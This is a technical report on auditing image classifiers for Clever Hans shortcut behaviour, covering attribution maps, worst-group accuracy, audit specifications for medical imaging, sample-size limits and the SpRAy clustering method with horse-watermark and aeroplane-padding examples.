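# Auditing vision models for Clever Hans behaviour before deployment

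## What Clever Hans behaviour is and why test accuracy misses it

In machine learning, a model shows Clever Hans behaviour when it gets right answers by relying on a cue it was not meant to use. An image classifier that detects cancer in tissue slides may respond to the tint of one hospital's slides, and a classifier of horse photographs may respond to a watermark in the corner. Such a model scores well as long as the cue predicts the right answer, but its accuracy can collapse when the cue no longer does, for instance on images from a new hospital. An audit for Clever Hans behaviour is a set of checks for such reliance, ideally done before deployment.

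### The horse and the name

Hans was a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. The horse answered questions about arithmetic, spelling, music and the calendar by tapping a hoof, even when von Osten was away and strangers asked the questions. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none.

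Pfungst, the psychologist who found the explanation that autumn, compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it (*Clever Hans*, 1911). When asked to read a number off a card, Hans tapped correctly in 98 percent of trials if the questioner knew the number and 8 percent if nobody did. For sums, two people each whispered one number to the horse, so that neither knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioner knew the answer. In trials with large blinders, he was correct 89 percent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 percent when he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the number they had in mind. Pfungst then asked for 3 plus 4 and deliberately kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

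Months of careful watching had failed because the questioner in every ordinary demonstration knew the answer. More demonstrations of that kind would not have helped, however many the horse got right. Pfungst had to create conditions in which following the cue and doing the arithmetic would lead to different answers.

The name entered machine learning through more than one line of work. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) used "horse", a term from his 2014 work, for a music-analysis system that only appears to solve its problem, and urged controlled tests like Pfungst's. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) told the story in connection with adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err. A software library of such attacks is called CleverHans. The key paper for image classifiers is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines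 Really Learn*, in which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found models whose excellent benchmark scores depended on incidental features of the image collection.

Other researchers write about shortcuts, spurious correlations or confounders. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) argues that these terms describe the same basic problem. In this report, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for the decision. An artifact is a shortcut that comes from how people made or collected the images, such as a watermark, a ruler or a scanner tag.

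### From pixels to a class score

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so 49,152 numbers in all. The network passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before:

$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

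Here the $a_i$ are the incoming activations, the $w_{ij}$ are weights, $b_j$ is an offset, and $\rho$ is a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. With that function, incoming activations of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −0.3, and an offset of 0.1 give an activation of 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. If the second weight were −3, the sum would be −1.9 and the activation would be zero.

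Image networks usually apply the same weights at every position in the image, which produces a grid of activations called a channel. Taking the average or maximum over the grid reduces it to a single number. An auditor can therefore treat any neuron or channel as a function from an image to a number, and look at which images make that number large. Deeper layers tend to respond to more complex features than early ones. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

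Training adjusts a network's weights over many passes through the labelled images until its predictions mostly match the labels, but nothing in the procedure specifies which features the predictions should rely on. Steinmann and colleagues use the example of a network that learns to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds using labelled photographs, with no description of what makes a bird a waterbird. Since most waterbirds appear in front of water, the background predicts the label nearly as well as the bird does, and networks tend to pick up whichever feature is easier to fit.

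One way to see what a network used is to make an attribution map, which estimates how much each image region contributed to one prediction and is often shown as a heatmap. A common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the class score and divides it backwards through the network. If one neuron contributed 6 to a class score of 8 and another contributed 2, they receive 6 and 2, and each share is then split in the same way among the neurons of the layer before. This continues until every pixel has a score, and the pixel scores add up to the class score.

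Delzer and Bender (2026) give a clear example in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They added a watermark to photographs of faces, making it bolder on most of the smiling ones, and trained a network to tell smiling faces from others. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark, and in some images the mouth had little influence. However, each heatmap covers only one image, and the heatmap for an image without the cue can look reasonable.

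### Why validation images share the fault

Developers usually split their images at random. They train on one part, choose between versions of the model by accuracy on a second part, the validation set, and often keep a third for a final test. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training images, but not against one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split carries the patterns of the whole collection into every part.

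Delzer and Bender trained faulty models mainly to compare methods for repairing them, but the models' results before repair also show how far validation can mislead. One of their datasets, Camelyon17, consists of microscope images of tissue, either healthy or with breast cancer metastases. They took images from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour, one pinkish and the other more purple. In what they call the symmetric version, 98 percent of the healthy images came from hospital A and 98 percent of the cancer images from hospital B. They trained on 800 images and validated on 200 with the same proportions.

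The model reached 99.0 percent accuracy on the validation images. On a test set with equal numbers of images from each of the four combinations of class and hospital, its accuracy was 55.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

Those four combinations are groups. A group is all the images that share both a class and the presence or absence of a given shortcut (here, which of the two tints the slide has). If group $g$ has $n_g$ images and the model gets a fraction $a_g$ of them right, then for $G$ groups:

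$$\text{overall} = \frac{\sum_g n_g a_g}{\sum_g n_g}, \qquad \text{average group} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g a_g, \qquad \text{worst group} = \min_g a_g$$

Delzer and Bender report 99.0 percent overall accuracy on the validation set, 75.0 percent average group accuracy and 0.0 percent worst-group accuracy. The set has 200 images, so the model made two errors, and the two group figures are only possible if both errors fell in the same two-image group. The table puts them among the cancer slides from hospital A, but they could equally have been the healthy slides from hospital B, since the totals would be the same.

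| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, hospital A | 98 | 98 | 100% |
| Healthy, hospital B | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Cancer, hospital A | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Cancer, hospital B | 98 | 98 | 100% |
| All images | 200 | 198 | 99.0% |

The average group accuracy is (100 + 100 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 75 percent, and the worst group's accuracy is zero. The failure barely lowers overall accuracy because the failing group makes up one percent of the images. On the balanced test set, with 1,700 images per group, accuracy on the worst group was 9.2 percent, or about 156 correctly classified images.

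A model that used only the tint would get the two large groups entirely right and the two small ones entirely wrong, scoring 98 percent on the validation set and 50 percent on the balanced test. The real model scored only about five points higher on the balanced test. A model that ignored the tint and got 90 percent of every group right would be far more useful at a third hospital. A developer choosing by validation accuracy would still pick the tint-only model, so ordinary validation can favour a shortcut as well as miss it.

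Checking accuracy by group on the training images would not have helped either. The Camelyon17 model got 100 percent in every group there, since eight images in a small group are few enough to memorise. Even on held-out images, accuracy is unreliable for a group of two. A model that is right half the time on such images will get both right one time in four, so its worst group may look perfect.

The same pattern appeared to differing degrees in Delzer and Bender's other datasets. The first four rows below are the symmetric versions, in which class and shortcut agree 98 percent of the time.

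| Task | Shortcut | Validation accuracy | Average group accuracy (test) | Worst-group accuracy (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | Watermark opacity | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Healthy or cancer tissue | Hospital tint | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond or not | Gender of the person | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Stage of ovarian follicle | Follicle size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

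The three models with the highest validation scores have the three lowest worst-group accuracies. According to Delzer and Bender, the result for hair colour is milder because gender is complicated to recognise from a face, so using it as a shortcut simplifies the task less than using a watermark does. The strength of the correlation also matters. When they drew the healthy tissue images equally from both hospitals and kept the 98 percent imbalance only among the cancer images, worst-group accuracy on the test set rose from 9.2 to 42.1 percent.

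Each result comes from one model trained on a small dataset, and in the first four rows the researchers set the strength of the correlation themselves, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much accuracy a typical deployed model would lose. But Delzer and Bender used the follicle collection unaltered, with class and size agreeing in about 82 percent of the 1,507 images, and the model still correctly classified fewer than half of the images in its worst group.

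Developers can compute worst-group accuracy only after they have identified the shortcut and labelled images for it. Delzer and Bender could do this because they knew about the tint. A developer who hasn't noticed the tint would see only the 99.0 percent accuracy and have no reason to doubt it.

### When an odd strategy is not a shortcut

A surprising heatmap can reflect a sound strategy. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed a network as it learned the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The attribution maps centred on the ball early in training, then gave more weight to the paddle, and late in training gave more weight to the corners of the playing field. The network had learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall, a very efficient strategy that good human players also use. Someone who did not know the game might take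 the weight on the corners for an artifact.

Their pinball example is harder to classify. The network scored endlessly by nudging the table and never needed the flippers. This works in the software but would fail on a real machine, which tilts after a few hard shoves. Whether it counts as a fault depends on what the network is for.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, suggests that a network might succeed through features that generalise well but that people cannot recognise, perhaps because no one has a concept for them yet. An auditor who rejected every strategy that looked strange would reject that network along with those that rely on tint.

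One can partly test whether a feature is valid or a shortcut, because a shortcut stops working when its link to the label breaks, while a valid feature should keep working. This test does not settle every case, since some links hold almost everywhere. Waterbirds, for example, do spend more time on water, so faulty data collection did not create the link between bird and background. Steinmann and colleagues point out that the background counts as spurious only because the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics. If the task were to classify them by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage would be spurious.

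So calling a feature spurious requires a decision about the task, and usually some knowledge of the field. In the follicle data, the proper criterion for recognising a growing follicle is the number of layers of granulosa cells around the egg, and an auditor would need a specialist to identify it. A layperson would probably accept size as a sensible criterion, because growing follicles tend to be larger.

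An audit starts by specifying, with people who know the field, which features the model may and may not use. The auditor then looks for images or neurons that stand out, since these can reveal cues nobody suspected. Probing tests whether the network's activations carry a particular cue. In an intervention, the auditor changes only that cue in the image and records what happens to the output, much as Pfungst did when he held his head still until the fourteenth tap. Someone then has to decide from this evidence whether to release the model, repair it or hold it back.

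## Setting up the audit: intended features, access and test images

Before looking at any of the model's results, the auditor and experts in the field write down how the model should decide.

### Features the model must, may and must not use

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formalizes such a statement. A task maps a set of input features $F_{\text{input}}$ to a target, and people designate some of these features, $F_{\text{relevant}} \subseteq F_{\text{input}}$, as relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside $F_{\text{relevant}}$ is spurious, however strong it is. In practice, experts often find a feature acceptable but not necessary, so it helps to have three categories instead of two: features the model must use, may use, and must not use.

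Skin-lesion classifiers show why the middle category matters. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers, two of them smartphone apps. They generated pairs of similar images, one that a classifier labelled benign and one it labelled malignant, and two dermatologists independently noted the differences. All five classifiers responded to the lesion's pigmentation, as dermatologists do. Several also responded to brown spots on the surrounding skin, which may reflect sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, but are not in any established diagnostic guideline. The researchers considered reliance on lighting and colour balance almost certainly undesirable.

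The table below is a possible specification for a model that distinguishes melanoma from harmless lesions in dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifier that shows deeper layers of skin.

| Feature | Rule | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion border | Must use | An irregular border should raise the melanoma score |
| Lesion colour | Must use | Darker pigment and more colours should raise the score |
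| Lesion size | May use | Clinically relevant, but apparent size varies with magnification |
| Brown spots on nearby skin | May use, unresolved | Possible sign of sun exposure; experts may disagree |
| Skin tone, lighting | May use as a reference only | Needed to judge the lesion's colour; must not move the score by themselves |
| Rulers, band-aids, ink marks | Must not use | They come from how staff handled or photographed the lesion |

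The rule for skin tone and lighting is the hardest to write. Banning any use of them would be unworkable because a model can't judge how dark a lesion is without comparing it with the surrounding skin. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, warn that a network's representation of lesion colour may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone. But DeGrave and colleagues found that darker surrounding skin was associated with malignant predictions in all five classifiers, most prominently in one trained only on light skin. The condition in the table therefore allows a model to compare a lesion with the surrounding skin, but doesn't allow skin tone or lighting to affect the prediction directly.

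Ink marks are a different case because, as Pahde and colleagues point out, a dermatologist's mark on the skin can have a medical meaning without any causal effect on the outcome. A model that relies on the mark is relying on the dermatologist's suspicion, which is missing when a patient photographs an unmarked mole at home.

The specification should also give the direction of each effect and the type of image it applies to. ModelDerm, one of the five classifiers, would have met a rule that only required it to "use pigmentation", even though it treated darker pigmentation in dermoscopic images as a sign that a lesion was benign. Its developers had trained it only on ordinary clinical photographs.

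Ideally, experts fill in the table separately and before seeing any heatmaps, because a plausible heatmap might lead them to accept a feature they would otherwise reject. If they disagree about a feature, the auditor can mark it as unresolved and report how much the model depends on it, without counting that dependence as a failure.

### Listing suspects from the history of the data

Experts can often recall shortcuts that also hold outside the dataset, such as water behind waterbirds. The auditor has to go through the records to find dataset artifacts.

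The auditor should first list every site and device, with dates and the number of images of each class. Draft guidance from the FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, gives the example of a collection in which one instrument produced all the images of diseased patients, or in which the melanoma photographs include a ruler. For skin images, the auditor can start with the seven artifacts annotated in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020): dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches.

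File processing is easier to overlook. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, traced DermaMNIST back to its source, HAM10000, whose images measure 600 by 450 pixels. DermaMNIST's creators had shrunk these to 28 by 28. For experiments at 224 by 224, they enlarged the small versions instead of returning to the originals, which left the images visibly blocky. Every image went through the same steps, but if only one hospital's images had, the blockiness would have identified the hospital.

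The auditor also needs to ask who labelled the images, how, and under what instructions. The diagnoses in HAM10000 come from tissue examination, confocal microscopy, follow-up visits or expert consensus. Doctors are more likely to biopsy a lesion that worries them and may ink it first, so ink could predict both the source of the label and the label itself. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026), which studies annotations of skin features that vary with skin tone, tested whether three signals from a trained model could pick out images where annotators had possibly omitted erythema, or reddening. It measured this by AUROC, the chance that a random image with a possible omission scores higher than a random image without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One signal scored 0.48, while a baseline that used only the disease scored about 0.72. A model that has learned an annotation fault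 may therefore be a poor tool for finding it.

Patient mix covers age, sex, skin tone, severity of disease and treatment already given. *SHORTKIT-ML* gives the example of models that used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Drains treat the condition, so a model that relies on them will do worst on untreated patients. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, note that networks can tell sex from brain scans, although clinicians generally cannot do so reliably. Sex therefore belongs on the list of suspected features even if no one can point to where it shows in the image.

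Next, the auditor counts how often each suspect feature appears with each label. Suppose a collection has 200 images of melanomas and 800 of benign lesions, and a ruler appears in 120 of the melanoma images and 80 of the benign ones. Melanomas then make up 60 percent of the images with a ruler (120/200) and 10 percent of those without one (80/800). A model that relied only on the ruler would correctly classify 840 of the 1,000 images. The auditor should first test features with a gap this wide.

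A list made this way will still have gaps, and one experiment suggests how large they can be. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) describes networks trained on images after researchers removed first the colours inside the lesion, then its border, then its size. The networks still classified much better than chance. A developer who can train models could repeat this test on any collection with little effort. A good score with the lesion gone means that something else in the images predicts the label, whether or not it is on the list.

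The amount of detail in the records depends on the field. Radiology scanners save files in a standard format, DICOM, with tags for the device and its settings. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) recommends collecting the tags specific to each type of scan, such as echo time and magnet strength for MRI, and checking that the values are consistent and biologically plausible. Dermatology had no implemented DICOM standard when DeGrave and colleagues wrote, so an auditor of skin images may have to identify the device through correspondence with the clinic. *VIDS* (2026) proposes a standard for organising annotated datasets, which it says DICOM does not cover. It adds that an archive can have a thorough written description and still be completely unstructured.

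Even formal guidance does not always cover these points. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* reviewed 16 guidance documents and found that 13 addressed the reference standard or annotation process and 12 addressed image preprocessing. If the records are missing, the auditor should keep the item on the list and mark it as suspected but untested.

### What each level of access allows

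The usual terms for access are black-box, grey-box and white-box, but authors define them differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to the system, including its weights and activations, and puts training data and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access. An audit report should therefore state exactly what the auditor had access to.

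| Access | Checks it adds | Candidate model | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Accuracy by group; intervention tests for named suspects | A buyer can run the vendor's model on the buyer's own audit set | The auditor can also compare logged outputs across sites, devices and dates |
| Weights, no training data | Attribution maps, outlier-based search and probing, on the auditor's own images | A cue absent from those images will stay hidden | The auditor must first confirm that the weights match the version in use |
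| Weights and training data | Counts of suspects against labels; search of the training images; leakage checks | The developer can still collect images for missing groups | The auditor also needs the data behind every later update |
| Ability to retrain | Planted shortcuts; comparison with a model trained on balanced data | Results can guide the choice between versions | A retrained copy is a different model, so it gives only indirect evidence about the one in use |

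The last row can require a lot from the auditor. For example, the method of Achara and colleagues compares the audited model with two others, one trained on data balanced for an attribute such as sex and one trained to predict that attribute. The auditor needs training images, attribute labels and enough computing power to train two extra models.

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can establish from outputs alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence of how the specific system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues reply in effect that queries can show that a failure exists but can't show that none does, and that the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. Much of their evidence concerns deliberate attacks and language models, but the argument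 also applies to Clever Hans behaviour in vision models. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on rulers can add one to an image and watch the output, but one who hasn't thought of rulers has little to go on without seeing inside the model or its data.

The form of the output also matters, because a predicted class can hide a change in the score. If adding a ruler lifts the melanoma score from 0.30 to 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, an auditor who receives only the predicted class will see no change. Providing scores takes the vendor little effort. For vendors who fear leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through a restricted interface or on the developer's premises, so that the weights stay with the developer.

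The auditor should also define what counts as the model. For systems that take text along with images, this includes the prompt. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that adding worked examples to the prompt, without changing the weights, improved skin-lesion classification for patients with darker skin and worsened it for those with lighter skin.

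### How many images the audit needs

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of some kind of image, and the auditor tests $n$ independent images of that kind. The chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n$$

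With any higher failure rate, the auditor would have seen at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

| Images tested, no failures | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Some groups in Delzer and Bender's validation set contain only two images. A model that fails on three quarters of such images could still get both right.

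When there are $k$ failures, the auditor solves the fuller equation

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

One failure in 300 raises the limit from 1.0 to about 1.6 percent.

These numbers apply to each group separately, and the groups that expose a shortcut are the rare ones. Band-aids in dermoscopic images occur mostly beside benign lesions, so the informative group is melanomas with a band-aid. The stronger the correlation, the fewer such images exist. If a group makes up 1 percent of a clinic's images, a random sample needs about 30,000 images to contain 300 from that group. Seeking out the rare group takes far less work, provided the auditor reweights the groups to their real shares before quoting any overall accuracy. Editing the cue into other images can also supply enough examples, though it tests something slightly different.

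Testing many groups requires more images. If an audit sets a separate 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate for each of ten groups, the chance that at least one limit is too low can reach 40 percent. Dividing the 5 percent error allowance among the ten groups keeps that chance to at most 5 percent, but raises the number of failure-free images needed to rule out a 1 percent failure rate from 299 to 528 per group.

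All of this assumes that the images are independent. HAM10000 has 10,015 images but only 7,470 lesions, because doctors photographed many lesions more than once. If 300 images show 100 lesions, and the model is always either right on every photograph of a lesion or wrong on every one, the effective sample size is 100 and the limit is 3 percent instead of 1 percent. The FDA draft calls for confidence intervals that account for repeated measurements of the same patient. The simplest cautious approach is to use the number of patients as the sample size.

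Some groups will stay too small whatever the auditor does. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* describes a hospital committee evaluating a chest X-ray model. When a group is too small, the committee records an evidence gap instead of inferring that the model is safe for those patients, and may then require radiologists to review their cases more closely.

### Keeping the audit set separate

Because models can memorise training images, a few that leak into the audit set can make a failing rare group look sound.

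Abhishek and colleagues found that DermaMNIST's creators had split it by image rather than by lesion. As a result, 886 images, showing 641 lesions, overlapped between the training and test parts. Grouping images by lesion number removed most of the problem, but some of the numbers were wrong. The researchers used software to compute the similarity of all of the roughly 50 million pairs of images, then reviewed the 1,000 most similar. In 18 of these pairs, both images showed the same lesion under different numbers, and seven of the 18 had one image in the training set and the other in another part. All 18 were among the 500 most similar pairs, which suggests that few others remain. An auditor with the training data can likewise split it by patient and then look for near-duplicates.

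Separate patients from the same hospital still share its scanner, rulers and routines. The FDA's January 2025 draft says that test data should generally come from sites not used in development, and suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finalising the draft was among the agency's top priorities for the coming year. But the systematic review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* found that most of the studies it covered lacked a clearly independent prospective group of external patients.

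Test images from new sites only help if the shortcut's link to the label is weaker there. If dermatologists everywhere put a ruler beside the lesions that worry them, images from three more hospitals will contain the same correlation, and the model will pass at all three. The auditor still has to collect images of melanomas without rulers and harmless moles with them.

The audit images should go through exactly the same processing as images in real use. The FDA draft warns that quality filters may discard difficult cases along with poor photographs, making the model's performance look better than it is. It suggests counting the images the filter removes and recalculating the results as if the model had failed on all of them.

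### Fixing the pass criteria in advance

If the team sets the threshold after seeing the results, almost any model can pass. In its draft, the FDA therefore asks developers to finalise the study protocol and analysis plan before they run the validation, and not to adjust the model based on the test results. It also asks them to judge the model by a confidence limit, not the observed rate alone, so that a model can't pass by luck on a small sample.

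For the skin-lesion model, one criterion might read: adding a ruler changes the predicted class in at most 1 percent of images, judged by the 95 percent upper confidence limit. The model meets this criterion if no predictions change in a test of 299 images, or if at most one changes in a test of 473. The team has to choose between these plans beforehand. If they start with 299 images and add another 174 when they see one change, a model whose true rate is exactly 1 percent would pass 7.6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent under either plan alone. The 1 percent limit is a judgement about harm, and it should be stricter for a tool that decides who gets a biopsy than for one that sorts an image archive.

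Each rule in the specification needs a criterion of this kind, including the "must use" rules, because a model that ignored both rulers and the lesion's border would satisfy every prohibition and still be useless.

The auditor cannot set criteria in advance for cues that nobody has anticipated, but can prepare for them by splitting the audit set by patient into two parts, searching freely in one and leaving the other untouched. When the search finds a new cue, the experts decide whether the model may use it, and the team sets a threshold and then runs the test on the second part.

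## Searching the images for unusual decision strategies

A list of suspects contains only cues that someone has thought of. To find others, the auditor can compute an attribution map for every image of a class and check whether some of the maps form a separate group. If most maps for "horse" highlight the animal but forty highlight the same corner, the auditor should look at those forty photographs. A person can compare a few dozen maps by eye but not thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), in which software sorts the maps into groups and a person judges what each group means. SpRAy requires the model's weights but no labels for the shortcut, and an auditor can run it on the part of the audit set reserved for free searching.

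### Computing and shrinking the maps

SpRAy starts from maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Let $R_j$ be the relevance, or share of the class score, already assigned to neuron $j$, and let $z_{ij}$ be the contribution that neuron $i$ in the layer before made to it, typically activation times weight. Neuron $i$ then receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Suppose two neurons have relevance 4 and 2. If neuron $i$ supplied 3 of the first one's input of 4, and 0.5 of the second one's input of 2, it receives 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. If one other neuron supplied the rest, it receives 2.5, and the layer still adds up to 6. No layer gains or loses relevance. For pixels $p$ and class score $f(\mathbf{x})$, this conservation rule is:

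$$\sum_p R_p = f(\mathbf{x})$$

The plain LRP formula becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with relevance 1 received inputs of 5.1 and −5.0, they sum to 0.1, and the formula assigns them relevances of 51 and −50. Practical versions reduce this effect, for instance by adding a small constant to the denominator or giving positive contributions extra weight. Two auditors using LRP may therefore get different maps, so they should report which version they used.

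The next step is to shrink the maps to a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance within each cell of a 20 by 20 grid, which leaves 400 numbers per image. This makes the analysis faster and less sensitive to small shifts in position. They got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50, so the size seems to matter little, at least for their photographs.

### Sorting the maps into groups

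The software then builds a graph in which every map is a node, linked to the $k$ maps most similar to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of images, or about six for a class with 300. The link weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if either map is among the other's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. With $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$ as the number of links of map $i$, and $D$ as the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal, the graph Laplacian is

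$$L = D - W$$

For any list $v$ that assigns one number to each image,

$$v^\top L v = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2$$

This sum is small when linked images have similar numbers. An eigenvector of $L$ is a list of numbers that $L$ only multiplies by a factor, called its eigenvalue. For an eigenvector of length 1, the sum equals the eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues assign similar numbers to linked images.

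In an example with five maps, three are all linked to each other and the other two are linked only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, with one zero for each separate group. One eigenvector assigns −0.37 to each of the first three maps and 0.55 to each of the other two, which makes the groups easy to identify. Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link of weight 0.1 connects the two groups, the second eigenvalue rises from 0 to about 0.08, while the larger ones stay near 2 and 3. The jump from 0.08 to about 2 is called the eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before it is the likely number of groups, which is two in this example. When groups overlap heavily, the gap disappears and the eigenvalues no longer give a usable count.

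Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, which lets an auditor compare classes of different sizes. The software groups the images by using each image's entries in the first few eigenvectors as its coordinates and applying a standard clustering method. The auditor then views each cluster's images beside their heatmaps and asks the field experts whether the specification allows the features that the heatmaps highlight.

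### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of objects. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises local image patterns statistically. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 percent for the Fisher vector model.

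Their attribution maps were very different. The network's maps for "horse" formed one connected cluster. Those of the Fisher vector model had clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues, and the clusters showed four strategies:

- a horse, often with its rider
- a source tag in upright photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in wide photographs

The tag was a copyright line from an online collection of horse pictures. It appeared at the bottom of about a fifth of the horse images, and nobody had reported it in nearly a decade of the benchmark's use. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's prediction was practically unchanged. The Fisher vector model also classified a picture of a sports car on a meadow as a horse after they added the tag.

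Running the same clustering on the photographs themselves, without attribution maps, produced one main cluster. The tag covers few pixels, so it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it can dominate their attribution maps. Comparing the two models' accuracy by class did not help either. The largest differences were in classes such as bird, dog and sheep, while horse, boat and aeroplane did not stand out.

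The researchers had already seen the tag in individual heatmaps, so the horse result shows that SpRAy can recover a known fault. The aeroplane result is better evidence that it can find a new one, because the researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed that the neural network was using the edges of some aeroplane images. The network needed square inputs, so its developers had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the rest of the square by repeating the border pixels. For a plane in the sky, this produced plain blue strips above and below the picture. SpRAy isolated a small cluster of heatmaps that highlighted those strips.

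The researchers tested this by changing the padding. Mirroring the picture, cropping it, or filling the strips with a random colour or with noise all lowered the average aeroplane score for aeroplane photographs. Noise lowered it most, and sky-blue padding had the smallest effect. On photographs without aeroplanes, plain padding in a fitting colour raised the aeroplane score, and strips at the top and bottom raised it more than strips at the sides. Still, the network mostly recognised aeroplanes from the aeroplanes themselves. A distinct cluster shows that some predictions draw on a cue, but the auditor needs to alter the cue to find out how much it matters.

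The eigenvalues can also help an auditor decide which classes to examine first. When the Fisher vector model's classes were sorted by second eigenvalue, "horse" came first and "boat" second, with a noticeable gap before the rest. The boat maps highlighted water, and the boats themselves often counted as evidence against the class. The same model also relied on plain sky in the upper part of aeroplane photographs. This was easier to see in a two-dimensional plot of the maps than in the eigenvalues, so an auditor who examined only the classes with a clear eigengap could have missed it.

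### From twenty classes to a thousand

Reading the eigenvalues by hand is practical for 20 classes but not for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes and over a million photographs. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automated the ranking with a separability score. It compares how far apart the clusters of a class are with how spread out each one is:

$$S^{(b)} = \sum_k (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top, \qquad S^{(w)} = \sum_k \sum_{x_i \in c_k} (x_i - \mu_k)(x_i - \mu_k)^\top$$

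Here $x_i$ is the position of image $i$ in the eigenvector coordinates, $\mu_k$ is the mean of cluster $c_k$, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the images. In one dimension, the clusters {0, 1} and {9, 10} have a between-cluster scatter of 40.5 and a within-cluster scatter of 1. The clusters {0, 1} and {2, 3} have a between-cluster scatter of only 2 and the same within-cluster scatter, so the first pair is much better separated. Anders and colleagues computed a normalised score of this kind for several clusterings of each class and averaged the scores into one number, $\tau$.

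They used $\tau$ to rank the ImageNet classes for VGG16, a widely used network. "Laptop" stood out because it had a large cluster of almost identical pictures of the same digitally rendered laptop lid with different patterns on it. The images in one "garbage truck" cluster shared a watermark. The "carton" class contained one watermark in Chinese characters at the centre and another in Latin letters at the bottom right, and the second also appeared in other classes. In "stole", a garment worn around the shoulders, the maps for one cluster highlighted the heads of shop mannequins.

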